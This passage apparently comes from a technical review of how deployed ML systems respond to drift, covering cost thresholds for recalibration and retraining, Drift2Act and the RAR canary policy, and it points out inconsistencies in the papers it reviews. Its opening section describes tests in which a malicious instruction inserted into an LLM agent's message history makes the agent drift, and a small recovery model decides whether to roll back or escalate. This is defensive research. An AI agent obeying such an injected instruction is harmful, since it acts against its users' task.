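A small language model, separate from the agent, applies the rule. An external detector supplies the step where the drift seems to have started. The small model works backwards from that step, checking at each one whether the agent was still doing its task. If the agent wasn't, the model lists any changes the agent made, finds the documentation for the affected applications and judges whether each change is reversible. It stops after several consecutive steps that fit the task, then chooses rollback or escalation.

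The procedure only moves backwards from the suspected start of the drift, so it never examines later steps. If the detector flags step 12 as the start and the agent sent money at step 15, the small model would miss the payment and might choose rollback. The detector could prevent this by supplying the latest step, but then it would not be reporting when the drift began. The instructions for the final decision are also looser than the rule. They call for escalation if a change is irreversible or unrelated to the task, but give no clear instruction for a reversible change related to the task.

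The researchers trained the small model with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward r. Its advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the four) / (standard deviation of the four)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Eight of the nine parts of the reward check the format and length of an answer, and a larger language model scores the content. On 100 new prompts, training raised the average reward of a model with 2 billion parameters from 3.68 to 5.15. The content score for listing an agent's actions rose from 0.53 to 0.90, but the score for judging whether changes were reversible rose only from 0.72 to 0.78.

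El Hamraoui and colleagues then tested recovery on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as email and payments. They made the agent drift by inserting a malicious instruction into its message history. The table shows the percentage of task goals completed. The large recovery model is the same model the agent used.

| Cause of drift, and agent | No drift | No recovery | Small trained recovery model | Large recovery model |
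|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off, GPT-4o | 35.3 | 0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Persistent, GPT-4o | 42.5 | 0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Persistent, GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Without training, the small model recovered nothing in the first setting. With training, its results there were close to GPT-4o's, but 40 tasks are too few to rank the two. Even with no drift, GPT-4o scored 35.3% in one experiment and 42.5% in the other. When the malicious instruction was still present after the rollback, the weaker agent often failed to use the warning.

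In all these tests the drifting agent only read data, so rollback was always the right choice. The results show that the small model can usually find a suitable point to return to, but they don't show whether it can tell when to escalate. None of the tests covered recovery after an agent had changed something, when a wrong rollback would do the most harm.

The rule could also send many cases to people. If an agent has an independent one-in-five chance of changing something at each step, ten steps of drift will include at least one change 89% of the time. Reviewers with limited capacity, like the lender's underwriters, could soon fall behind. El Hamraoui and colleagues plan to let the system undo reversible changes itself and escalate only the rest. That would reduce the reviewers' work but rely on the small model's judgement of which changes are reversible, the skill that improved least in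 training.

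## Choosing an action by cost and evidence

Handoff and rollback can limit harm, but if conditions have changed, the lender still has to repair its model. Once it has ruled out a broken data feed, it usually chooses between recalibrating the model, which is cheap but may not be enough, and retraining it, which is expensive.

### When to try the cheap fix first

The cheap fix costs c₁ and takes d₁ steps, and the expensive fix costs c₂ and takes d₂ steps. Both step counts include the time to find out whether the fix worked. The lender loses L per step while the fault remains. The cheap fix works with probability p, and the expensive one always works.

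Going straight to the expensive fix costs

c₂ + L d₂

If the lender tries the cheap fix first, it pays c₁ + L d₁ in every case. With probability 1 − p it then has to pay for the expensive fix as well, so the expected cost is

c₁ + L d₁ + (1 − p)(c₂ + L d₂)

Setting the second total below the first and cancelling what they share gives

p > (c₁ + L d₁) / (c₂ + L d₂)

The cheaper fix is worth trying first when its chance of working is greater than the full cost of trying it, including losses, divided by the full cost of the more expensive fix. For example, if recalibration costs a tenth as much as retraining, it is worth trying first when it has more than a one-in-ten chance of working.

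The costs in the table, 0.2 for recalibration and 12 for retraining, come from Lamaakal and colleagues. The durations, 50 steps for recalibration and 200 for retraining, are assumptions.

| Loss per step | Full cost of recalibrating | Full cost of retraining | Recalibrate first if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 50.2 | 212 | 0.24 |

As the loss per step grows, the costs of the two fixes matter less and the threshold approaches d₁/d₂, which is 0.25 here. Even in an emergency, then, recalibration is worth trying first if it has at least a one-in-four chance of success.

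The formula charges the lender for losses throughout d₁, even if the cheap fix works. That suits a fix that takes time to apply. Recalibration takes effect almost at once, and most of d₁ is spent waiting for labels that show whether it worked. The lender then bears those losses only if the fix fails, and the condition becomes

p > (c₁ + L d₁) / (c₂ + L (d₁ + d₂))

This lowers the two thresholds from 0.12 to 0.11 and from 0.24 to 0.19. But if labels take 300 steps to arrive and L is 1, the threshold is 0.59, because a failed recalibration would go unnoticed for that long.

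A lender facing a long wait can recalibrate and start retraining at the same time. Compared with recalibrating first, this wastes c₂ if recalibration would have been enough, but avoids a loss of L d₁ if it would not. Doing both is cheaper when

p c₂ < (1 − p) L d₁

With a 50-step wait, the lender should do both if p, the probability that recalibration will work, is below 0.81 when L is 1, but only if p is below 0.17 when L is 0.05. With a 300-step wait and L at 1, the lender should do both if p is below 0.96.

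Handoff replaces L with the cost of the handoff, including any errors the reviewers make. Lamaakal and colleagues use a cost of 0.3 per step, which makes the threshold in the first formula (0.2 + 15) / (12 + 60) = 0.21. That is close to the 0.24 for a loss of 1 per step, so handoff hardly affects which fix should come first, but it greatly reduces the total cost.

| | Model keeps deciding | People decide during the repair |
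|---|---|---|
| Retrain immediately | 212 | 72 |
| Recalibrate first | 156 | 51 |

Handing off cuts the cost by about two-thirds in either row, while choosing the better order cuts it by about a quarter. But if L is 0.05, a handoff at 0.3 per step costs more than the harm it prevents, so the lender should leave the model in service.

The same reasoning can order a longer list of fixes. The operator divides each fix's chance of working by its full cost and starts with the highest ratio. Suppose the lender, before checking its feed, estimates a 20% chance of a broken feed, a 50% chance of a calibration fault and a 30% chance of a problem that only retraining can solve. Checking and repairing the feed together cost 1 unit, recalibration costs 10 and retraining costs 60. The lender should check the feed, then recalibrate, then retrain, at an expected cost of 1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 27. Retraining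 immediately would cost 60 and would not repair a broken feed. The factory action plans described earlier order their checkpoints by likelihood or by ease of checking, and this ratio combines the two.

All these formulas assume that a failed cheap fix leaves the lender no worse off. That is reasonable for a new intercept, which the lender can remove, but less so for test-time adaptation, which can damage the model. The formulas also require a value for p, which the lender has to get from a diagnosis or records of past alarms. A rough value is often enough, because the thresholds are low. A lender that thinks recalibration has between a 40% and an 80% chance of working can try it before retraining without a more precise estimate.

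### Retraining as an investment

Many models have no single fault to repair. They get slightly worse each month, and the operator has to decide whether a new model would repay its cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat this as a forecasting problem. They measure the total cost over a number of periods as

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

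Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by what the operator would lose in a period if every prediction were wrong. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loan decisions a month, each wrong decision costs $100, and retraining costs $20,000 including approval. Then α = 20,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 0.2. Retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points for ten months, or by 4 points for five.

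A simple limit shows when retraining is not worth considering. Let G be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained in consecutive periods. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule over T periods contains at most

T − √(α / G)

retrainings. If the lender's consecutive monthly models never differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, the limit over a year is 12 − √(0.2 / 0.001), which is negative, so the lender should not retrain at all. If they differ by up to 0.5 points, the limit is five. The true optimum may be much lower. At 0.5 points, a single retraining in the middle of the year would save at most 0.21 for its cost of 0.2, and a second one would lose money.

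Above the limit, the operator needs a forecast. The method tests each past model on data from its own period and every later one, so eight models give 36 measurements. A linear regression then predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it is in use, the gap between the two, and a summary of how much the data have shifted. This lets the operator estimate the accuracy of models that have not been trained yet. Each forecast is a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and the software refits the regression as new results arrive.

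To decide whether to retrain now, the software simulates the total cost of retraining and of keeping the current model, assuming that it will apply the same rule in later periods. It picks the option with the lower 95th-percentile cost, which is the total that the operator has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

This allowance for uncertainty should make little difference as the method is set up. The method gives every forecast the same variance and treats forecast errors as independent. Both options cover the same number of periods, so they are about equally uncertain, and the one with the lower average will nearly always have the lower 95th percentile too. Regol and colleagues nevertheless report that the allowance improved their results. In practice, a forecast that overestimates a model's performance this month will probably do the same next month, so the total is more uncertain than the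 method assumes.

They tested the method on seven datasets against three drift detectors that trigger retraining and three versions of CARA, an earlier method that weighs the cost of retraining against that of keeping a stale model. The table summarises the total cost for values of α from free retraining to retraining so costly that even an operator who knew the future would never do it.

| Data | Forecasting | Best rival | Perfect foresight | Saving over best rival |
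|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 3.050 | 3.737 | 2.497 | 18% |
| Synthetic concept drift | 0.0668 | 0.0726 | 0.0627 | 8% |
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.422 | 5% |
| Game reviews | 0.3189 | 0.3202 | 0.3170 | 0.4% |
| Synthetic covariate shift | 0.3829 | 0.3841 | 0.3724 | 0.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1275 | 0.1% |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.230 | −0.5% |

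Forecasting had the lowest cost on six datasets. However, it saved less than half a percent on three of them, and the largest saving is based on only three trials. On flight delays, CARA did better by a small but statistically significant margin.

The electricity data show how the policies respond to price.

| Policy | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost |
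|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Retrain on a drift alarm (ADWIN) | 1.2 | 2.39 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The drift detector triggers the same number of retrainings regardless of their cost. It ranked second when the cost was low and last when it was high. The forecasting method adjusts to the cost, but when the cost was low it retrained less than half as often as it should have.

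In the last column, neither CARA nor perfect foresight ever retrained, so they followed the same policy, yet their costs differ by 0.10. The two results must come from different samples of the data. Forecasting's 0.09 advantage over CARA there is therefore not evidence that it is better, and the sampling difference may also account for part of its 5% saving on this dataset.

The method suits models that degrade in a regular way. It can't predict a sudden recession unlike anything in its history, although its summary of recent shift might help once the recession begins. It also assumes that the operator can measure each period's error rate before the next decision. The lender can't, so its forecasts would rely on results at least a year old.

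### What better predictions are worth

In the lender's calculation, each percentage point of error costs the same amount, but for many systems the cost per point varies. Suppose a bank has agreed to catch at least 70% of card frauds and pays a penalty if it falls short. Retraining that raises the share caught from 68% to 71% avoids the penalty, whereas a larger improvement from 72% to 78% does not change what the bank pays.

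In *Towards a Framework for Adapting Machine Learning Components*, Casimiro, Romano and colleagues (2022) split the decision into two estimates: how much retraining would improve the model's predictions, and how much those better predictions would raise the utility of the whole system, which is what the operator gains minus what it pays. They combine the estimates in a probabilistic model checker, which works through the possible sequences of actions and chance events in a mathematical model of the system to find the policy with the highest expected utility.

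A simulated job scheduler, in which a model chooses which of two computing platforms should run each job, shows why the second estimate matters. The model is right 95% of the time for familiar jobs and 50% of the time for unfamiliar ones. If the platforms differ a lot in speed, retraining is worthwhile when it takes few resources or when unfamiliar jobs become common. If most jobs take equally long on either platform, retraining is rarely worthwhile, even though the model is just as inaccurate, because a wrong choice adds almost no time. Longer training also reduces the benefit because the old model stays in use until training ends.

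The main test used a fraud detector and a public set of card transactions. According to the replication notes, *A Framework for Adapting Machine Learning Components* (2022), the researchers retrained the detector about 315 times, once every 10 hours of data, and recorded its performance before and after each time. They used these records to train predictors of how much a retraining would help. At each interval, the model checker compared retraining with doing nothing. The researchers varied the cost of retraining from 0 to 15 units, its duration from 0 to 5 hours, and the required share of frauds caught from 50% to 90%.

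Casimiro and colleagues report that the resulting decisions were significantly closer to the best possible ones than those made by retraining at fixed intervals or after performance fell. The method requires a history of retrainings to learn from. Generating it took about 12 hours on a 16-core machine, which is practical, and none of the trial models had to go into service. But a lender that retrained monthly would need 26 years to collect as many examples. It could replay its archived data and retrain at shorter intervals, as the researchers did, but neighbouring retrainings would share most of their data, so the lender would learn less from them than from the same number of monthly ones.

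### How Drift2Act chooses among seven actions

The methods described so far decide only whether to retrain. Drift2Act, a controller built by Lamaakal and colleagues, chooses among all seven actions in the first section's table. At each step it collects evidence of drift, estimates the type of drift, calculates a risk bound from a sample of labels, and picks an action.

The evidence consists of five signals, mostly from a comparison of the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 from the start of deployment.

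- The distance between the average features of the two sets, as the model represents them internally (the maximum mean discrepancy).
- How well a small classifier can tell the two sets apart.
- The change in the model's average uncertainty.
- The change in calibration error on cases whose labels have arrived.
- The largest distance between old and new inputs within any one subgroup, so that the rest of the population does not hide a local shift.

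Drift2Act then updates its belief, a probability for each of four states: no drift, covariate shift, concept drift and subgroup shift. It first allows for the chance that the state has changed since the last step, then weights each probability by how well the signals fit that state:

predicted belief in d = sum over every state d′ of (chance of moving from d′ to d) × (previous belief in d′)

new belief in d = (fit of signals to d) × (predicted belief in d) / (the same product summed over all states)

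A classifier trained on 200 simulated episodes of drift per dataset estimates how well the signals fit each state. Suppose the predicted belief is 94% for no drift and 2% for each other state, and the signals have a fit of 0.1 for no drift, 0.6 for covariate shift, 0.1 for concept drift and 0.2 for subgroup shift. The belief in covariate shift then rises from 2% to 11%. If the same signals keep appearing and the state is unlikely to have changed in between, the belief rises to about 41% after the second time and 79% after the third.

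This is too fast because the update treats consecutive windows as independent, even though the window moves by only one input per step and consecutive windows share 255 of their 256 inputs. A single unusual batch of inputs can therefore raise the controller's estimated probability of a shift to nearly 1 within a few steps. Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged is instead detected too slowly, because only the calibration signal can reveal it, and that signal can't be computed until labels arrive.

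The controller's gain table gives the expected benefit of each action in each state. Lamaakal and colleagues simulated drift, applied one action, and measured how much lower the error rate was after 150 steps than it would have been with no action. A gain of 1 means a reduction of 10 percentage points.

| State | Recalibrate | Adapt | Buy labels | Retrain | Roll back | Hand off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
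| No drift | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Covariate shift | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Concept drift | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Subgroup shift | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| **Cost** | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 per label | 12 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Some of these gains are hard to explain. Under concept drift, a rollback supposedly lowers the error rate by 6 points. But for two of the three main datasets, the simulated concept drift reassigns the labels without changing the images, so an earlier version of the model should do no better than the current one. Lamaakal and colleagues also report a gain from recalibration, but they recalibrate by dividing all the model's raw scores by one number. This never changes the model's top choice, so it can't change the error rate.

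If the risk bound is at or below 0.20, Drift2Act chooses among doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting and buying labels. It picks the action with the highest utility:

utility = (average gain, weighted by belief) − λ × (cost) − 50 × (predicted excess of the risk bound over 0.20)

The last term never affects this choice. The full controller uses the formula only when the bound is already within the limit, and no action has a negative gain, so the predicted excess is always zero.

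The weight λ sets how much cost matters, and Lamaakal and colleagues give no value for it. Suppose the controller assigns a probability of 80% to covariate shift and 20% to no drift. The average gain is then 0.30 for recalibration and 0.57 for adaptation. If λ is 0.1, recalibration has a utility of 0.28 and adaptation 0.47, so the controller adapts the model. If λ is 1, the utilities fall to 0.10 and −0.43, so it recalibrates instead.

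Other results imply that λ is at least 0.5. With a smaller value, the controller would recalibrate at every step, even when the estimated probability of a problem was zero, because the gain of 0.10 would exceed the cost of 0.2λ. On the main stream, however, it reportedly took unnecessary action in only 10% of steps. If λ is at least 0.5, the controller will never adapt the model, which is one of its four low-cost actions, because adaptation beats recalibration by at most 0.35 in gain and its extra cost, weighted by λ, is at least 0.40.

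### What happens above the risk limit

If the risk bound exceeds 0.20, Drift2Act ignores its diagnosis and hands cases off. It also schedules a rollback if at least 400 steps have passed since the last one. If not, it schedules retraining, provided at least 800 steps have passed since the last retraining. These cooldowns stop it from repeating an expensive action too often.

The controller doesn't give the first action time to work. When the bound first crosses the limit, the controller schedules a rollback. If the bound is still too high on the next step, the cooldown rules out another rollback, so the controller schedules retraining. If the bound is still too high 400 steps after the rollback, the controller rolls back again. The second rollback would discard the retrained model unless someone had meanwhile saved it as the validated version.

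Rolling back before retraining is a cheap-first rule, so the inequality at the start of this section shows when it makes sense. If the controller waited 50 steps for labels after a rollback, retraining took 200 steps, and people decided cases throughout, the threshold would be (1.5 + 15) / (12 + 60) = 0.23, so a rollback should come first if there is at least a 23% chance that a recent update caused the problem. That chance is close to zero when the controller assigns a very high probability to concept drift and nobody has updated the model recently, but a controller following this rule would still roll back.

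### Drift2Act's results

The main test used Camelyon17, a set of pathology images from several hospitals. The stream moved from one hospital to another and later returned to an earlier one. Labels arrived after 50 steps. A violation is a step on which the error rate exceeds 20%. When handoff is available, the error rate covers only the cases the model decides.

| Policy | Cost | Violations | Steps to recover | Lowest accuracy in any group |
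|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 71% |
| Hand off uncertain cases | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 74% |
| Drift2Act without the risk limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 78% |
| **Drift2Act** | **24.6** | **0** | **62** | **81%** |
| Retrain every 1,200 steps | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 77% |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 79% |

The methods ranked similarly on the other two streams. On DomainNet, which mixes photographs, paintings and drawings of the same kinds of object, Drift2Act had 1 violation at a cost of 29.8, the version without the risk limit had 11 at a cost of 22.5, and alarms alone had 63 at a cost of 4.1. On a stream of small photographs with artificial drift, Drift2Act had 0 violations at a cost of 21.2, the version without the risk limit had 8 at a cost of 16.8, and alarms alone had 52 at a cost of 2.6.

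Lamaakal and colleagues also removed parts of the controller one at a time. On the pathology stream, violations rose from 0 to 4 when a single drift score replaced the belief, to 3 when the controller used only the first signal, and to 2 when it requested labels at a fixed rate. The published figures conflict with one another and with the method, but taken at face value they show that every part helps and that the risk limit helps most.

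The violations and recovery times can't both be right. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of a shift until the error rate is at or below 20%, and each step above 20% is a violation. Drift2Act took 62 steps to recover, so it should have at least 62 violations, not 0. The alarm-only policy should have at least 210, not 46. Every row of the table has this problem. Perhaps the researchers counted violations in some other way, such as by episode, but then it is unclear what zero violations means.

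The costs are also inconsistent. Adapting costs 1 unit per step, so a policy that adapts at every step and has a total cost of 58 units has run for 58 steps. A policy that retrains every 1,200 steps, at 12 units each time, needs at least 3,600 steps to reach its total of 41.5. The alarm-only policy has a total of 3.2, although it takes no action and inaction has a cost of zero. So the totals can't all be sums of the listed costs over the same stream, and they don't measure how much safety each unit of cost adds.

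### Whether the labels can support the risk limit

At the listed cost per label, Drift2Act's total cost would cover at most 492 labels. Lamaakal and colleagues set a budget of 3,000 labels per stream but don't report how many the controller used.

The procedure requests 64 labels per step when the risk bound is too high, 32 when the signals are strong or the bound is within 2 percentage points of the limit, and 8 otherwise. It then calculates the bound from that step's sample. With 64 labels and no errors, the bound derived earlier is 0.31 on the first step. Because the bound also divides δ over time, it rises to 0.45 by step 1,074, when the first full window is available. Followed literally, the procedure can never certify a risk below 0.20, so Drift2Act would hand off cases at every step. At 0.3 units per step, 24.6 units would cover 82 such steps.

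On a more generous reading, the controller pools all its labels for the current window of 1,024 cases. If all 492 labels in the budget fell in the first full window, the margin would be 0.176, and the controller could keep predicting only if at most 2.4% of the labelled cases were errors. A tighter formula in the appendix, for samples that never pick the same case twice, raises this limit to about 7%. In both cases, no labels would be left for the rest of the stream.

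Pooling could work with many more labels, and the request rule would supply them. Each case stays in the window for 1,024 steps, and the controller draws at least 8 of the window's 1,024 cases at random on each step. Until the budget ran out, fewer than one case in a thousand would leave the window without a label request. The operator would then know the window's error rate almost exactly, but 3,000 labels would cost 150 units, six times Drift2Act's reported total.

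The most likely explanation is that the reported cost leaves out most of the labels. In another experiment, raising the price of a label from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the total cost only from 23.5 to 24.6. If the controller bought the same number of labels at both prices, it bought about 28. The rule for how many labels to request does not depend on their price, although Lamaakal and colleagues suggest that the controller buys fewer when labels are expensive. If Drift2Act spent its whole budget and the reported total omits that spending, it would be the most expensive policy in the table.

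The window's delay also means that the risk bound can't have detected the failure in time to bring about the reported recovery, unless the bound was already close to the limit. The window ends 50 steps in the past, so at the time of the recovery, 62 steps after a shift, only 13 of its 1,024 cases come from after the shift. If the shift raised the error rate from 10% to 50%, the window's average would have risen only to 10.5% by then, and it would pass 20% about 300 steps after the shift. Recovery took 62 steps with a 50-step label delay and 54 steps with no delay, so something other than fresh labels was probably responsible for most of it.

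### Repairing the design

Some of these weaknesses have simple remedies. The betting bound described earlier would need about 160 labels per window at an error rate of 10%, which would cost 8 units before any allowance for checking many windows. A shorter window would contain recent cases sooner, but labels would still take at least 50 steps to arrive.

Making better use of the diagnosis is harder because Drift2Act's utility formula undervalues lasting repairs. Drift2Act could apply the formula above the limit as well, with rollback and retraining among the options, but the formula weighs the full cost of an action against the reduction in error at a single moment 150 steps later. If λ is 0.5 and the controller assigns concept drift a probability of 1, handoff has a utility of 0.50, rollback −0.15 and retraining −4.95. The controller would therefore keep handing off cases, at a cost of 0.3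 units per step, and never retrain. After 40 steps, handoff would have cost as much as retraining once.

Regol and colleagues avoid this mistake by adding up the errors that a new model would prevent for as long as it stays in use. A controller could do the same for each repair and count handoff as a running cost until the repair is finished. It could estimate each repair's chance of working from the probabilities it assigns to each type of drift. These calculations would then yield the inequality for trying the lower-cost repair first, and the controller would use the risk bound only to decide whether people should take over in the meantime.

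## Testing a graded policy against simpler ones

A controller with many rules is worth building only if it outperforms a simple routine, such as retraining every month. In November 2026, Sadeghian and colleagues published the most demanding test so far of whether one does. Their policy, RAR (for retrain, alert, rollback), can leave the model alone, alert a person, retrain, or undo a retraining that went badly. They compared it with six simpler policies, and most of the results were unfavorable to RAR.

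### How the policy works

RAR retrains the model only when three conditions, called gates, all hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm and estimated when the shift began.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 cases. The window starts at the estimated onset, so the new model learns only from data after the shift.
3. The current model has lost at least 5 percentage points of accuracy since before the shift.

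If the detector raises an alarm but labels are scarce or accuracy has held up, RAR sends an alert and keeps the current model. It also sends an alert if there is no alarm but accuracy or data quality looks poor. After an alert, it monitors more closely for a while, and it retrains if the missing labels arrive while the alarm is still active.

A retrained model then goes through a canary release with two stages. It first serves a random 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, and then serves every case until 600 have labels. To stay in service, it must do better than the old model on the cases where exactly one of them is right. If the new model alone is right on a cases and the old one alone on b, the score is

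z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

and must be at least 1. With 40 cases against 30, z is 1.2 and the new model stays. With 36 against 30, z is 0.7 and the old model returns. This is a low bar, which a new model no better than the old one would clear about 16% of the time.

RAR rolls back during the canary if the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, if it does worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the inputs become corrupt. It then enters a hold, a period without retraining, to avoid repeating the failure. After a rollback for poor accuracy, the hold lasts 1,500 cases but can end early if accuracy collapses while labels are available and the inputs are clean. After a rollback for corrupt inputs, a fall in accuracy cannot end the hold, which lasts until the inputs have looked normal for 200 cases in a row or 5,000 cases have passed, whichever comes first.

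RAR has no handoff, so the model keeps deciding every case during an alert or a hold. It also can't recalibrate, but recalibration would rarely change the test results, because the test scores only whether each prediction is right.

### Fitting a cycle between shifts

All this checking takes time. If L_D is the detector's delay, τ the label delay, W the training window, θ the share of it that needs labels, W₁ and W₂ the labelled cases needed in the canary's two stages, and p the share of cases in the first stage, one full cycle takes about

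L = max(L_D, τ + θW) + (τ + W₁/p) + (τ + W₂)

cases from the start of a shift. In the main experiments, labels arrived 800 cases late. The wait for training labels is therefore 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 cases, the first stage takes 800 + 300/0.2 = 2,300, and the second takes 800 + 600 = 1,400. The cycle lasts 6,390 cases unless the detector takes longer than 2,690 to raise an alarm.

If shifts arrive closer together than that, RAR may promote a model fitted to conditions that have already ended. Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that RAR would do badly on such streams. They originally used a cycle of 4,790 cases, which omitted the two waits for labels during the canary, but correcting this did not change which streams passed the test.

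The formula gives the lender a long cycle because it counts the label delay three times. At 1,000 loans a month and with a one-year delay, those waits alone take three years. The training window must also be at least τ/(1 − θ) cases long, or 40,000 loans, which brings the cycle to 66,100 loans, or five and a half years. If the lender used missed payments in the first three months as an early label, a cycle would still take a year and a half.

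### How the test counts costs

The main measure is net utility:

utility = correct predictions − ρ × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

The ratio ρ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of one wrong prediction. In the previous section's example, retraining cost $20,000 and a wrong loan decision cost $100, so ρ was 200.

RAR does not use ρ to choose its actions, and neither do five of the six policies it was compared with. The researchers could therefore run these policies once and recalculate their utility for any ρ. On one stream, RAR's utility at a ρ of 1 was 1,225 units lower than that of a policy that retrained at every alarm, but its actions added up to the equivalent of 19.5 fewer retrainings. Each increase of 1 in ρ therefore narrows the gap by 19.5 units, and RAR catches up at a ρ of about 64.

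### Thirteen streams and six rivals

Eight of the streams are public datasets: electricity prices, forest cover, weather, airline delays, poker hands and three sets of insect-sensor recordings. The researchers made the other five from some of these datasets by adding abrupt, gradual or recurring drift, corrupted inputs, or corruption followed by drift.

| Policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| No response | Never change the model |
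| Periodic retraining | Retrain every 2,700 cases |
| Detector-triggered retraining | Retrain at every alarm and deploy at once |
| Alerts only | Send alerts but never change the model |
| Canary only | Retrain at every alarm, then use the two-stage canary |
| Cost-aware retraining | Retrain at an alarm if the expected gain covers the cost |

Every policy used the same learner, a Hoeffding tree, which is a decision tree that can grow as data arrive. The researchers ran each policy 30 times per stream with different random seeds.

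### Results at different costs

At a ρ of 1, either periodic or detector-triggered retraining had the highest utility on every stream, ahead of RAR. This is expected, because a retraining that counts against utility no more than one wrong prediction does is almost always worthwhile. The researchers had planned to test values of ρ up to 5, but RAR did well only at much higher values. On four streams, there was a limited range of ρ in which RAR beat detector-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and no response.

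| Stream | Beats detector-triggered retraining | Beats periodic retraining | Beats no response | Beats all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, corruption then drift | Always | Above 41 | Below 1,013 | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | Above 145 | Above 146 | Below 1,706 | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, added gradual drift | Above 135 | Above 162 | Below 1,984 | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, added abrupt drift | Above 64 | Above 237 | Below 961 | 237 to 961 |

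It is better to retrain more freely below these ranges and not to retrain at all above them. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five at least one of its limits differed between seeds.

The four successes come from only two datasets, and the unmodified electricity data are among the streams with disputed limits. The table leaves out the canary-only policy, which the published utilities imply beats RAR on both forest streams until ρ reaches about 250 on one and 300 on the other. At the lender's ratio of 200, RAR would therefore beat every rival that ignores costs on only one of the four streams, the one with corruption followed by drift.

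For each stream, Sadeghian and colleagues also ranked the six policies that ignore costs, then averaged the ranks across streams. At a ρ of 200, the canary-only policy averaged 2.69 and RAR 2.96, but the differences among the six policies were not statistically significant.

The prediction about cycle length fared better. On three streams, the shifts were far enough apart for a cycle to fit between them, and at a ρ of 1, RAR beat detector-triggered retraining on two of these. One was a set of insect recordings with documented shifts at least 25,497 cases apart. On the four streams where a cycle did not fit, RAR did worse on three and about the same on the fourth. Seven streams are too few to establish the rule, and one of the two wins became a loss with a different learner.

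The weather data show how a long cycle can waste effort. The stream lasts only 2.8 cycles, and RAR spent 46% of it in canary releases. It promoted two new models, but neither changed its prediction accuracy, measured to six decimal places.

### What the canary added

Adding a canary to detector-triggered retraining lowered utility on 11 of the 13 streams at a ρ of 1 and raised it on one. Removing the canary from RAR raised utility on 11 streams and lowered it on one. RAR rolls back only during a canary, so removing the canary also removed rollback.

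The canary lowers accuracy partly because it rejects useful models. On the forest data, the canary-only policy rolled back about 57 new models in each run. With 600 labelled cases, the smallest improvement the canary can reliably detect is 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how often the old and new models disagree, so it probably rejects many models that are only slightly better. It would need at least 1,695 cases to detect a one-point improvement.

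Delay can also cause errors. The old model still handles 80% of the 2,300 cases in the first stage. If the new model is 10 percentage points more accurate, the delay loses 0.8 × 2,300 × 0.1 = 184 correct predictions.

At a higher ρ, the canary helps even when it catches no bad models, because RAR retrains less often with it. On the forest data, RAR retrained about 60 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it. Judging by the retraining counts alone, the full policy starts to do better than the version without a canary at a ρ of roughly 370 to 480 on the four streams in the table. Below that, the simpler version does better, and it also beats the three rivals that RAR beats. So in the lower part of each range, RAR's advantage seems to come from its gates, which prevent retraining, and not from its ability to undo it.

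A canary could still pay for itself where a bad update does enough damage. Let q be the share of bad updates, B the loss that the canary prevents on each, and G what it costs on each good one. The canary pays if

qB > (1 − q)G

If one update in a hundred is bad and G is 184, B must exceed about 18,200 wrong predictions. A lender with 10,000 applications a day would reach that number in about ten days if a faulty update raised its error rate by 18 percentage points. Sadeghian and colleagues planned to measure B, the loss per bad update, directly by scoring each new model on the next 5,000 cases. They stopped because 167 of the 5,850 retrained models appeared too near the end of a stream to have 5,000 cases left, and their plan did not say how to handle these.

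### Fewer early retrainings

RAR did retrain less often than detector-triggered retraining before the shifts that the researchers added. On the electricity data with an abrupt shift, RAR retrained 60 times before the shift across all 30 runs, compared with 510 times for detector-triggered retraining. On each of the five modified streams, RAR's count was between an eighth and a third of the other method's. Some of the early retrainings were needed, because the original data also drift.

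At ρ = 1, RAR still had lower utility than detector-triggered retraining on four of those five streams. RAR's less frequent updates would matter more to a hospital that has to validate and approve every new version.

### A rival that considers costs

The cost-aware policy was RAR's strongest rival. When the detector raises an alarm, the policy retrains only if

Δ × H ≥ ρ

where Δ is the accuracy lost so far and H is the average number of cases between alarms, with a minimum of 2,700. For example, if the model has lost 5 points of accuracy and alarms come 4,000 cases apart, the policy expects a new model to save 200 wrong predictions. It retrains if ρ is 200 or less.

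With ρ at 1 or 10, this rule beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams. At 100, RAR did better on five. At 1,000, RAR did better on five and worse on seven, with no clear difference on the remaining stream.

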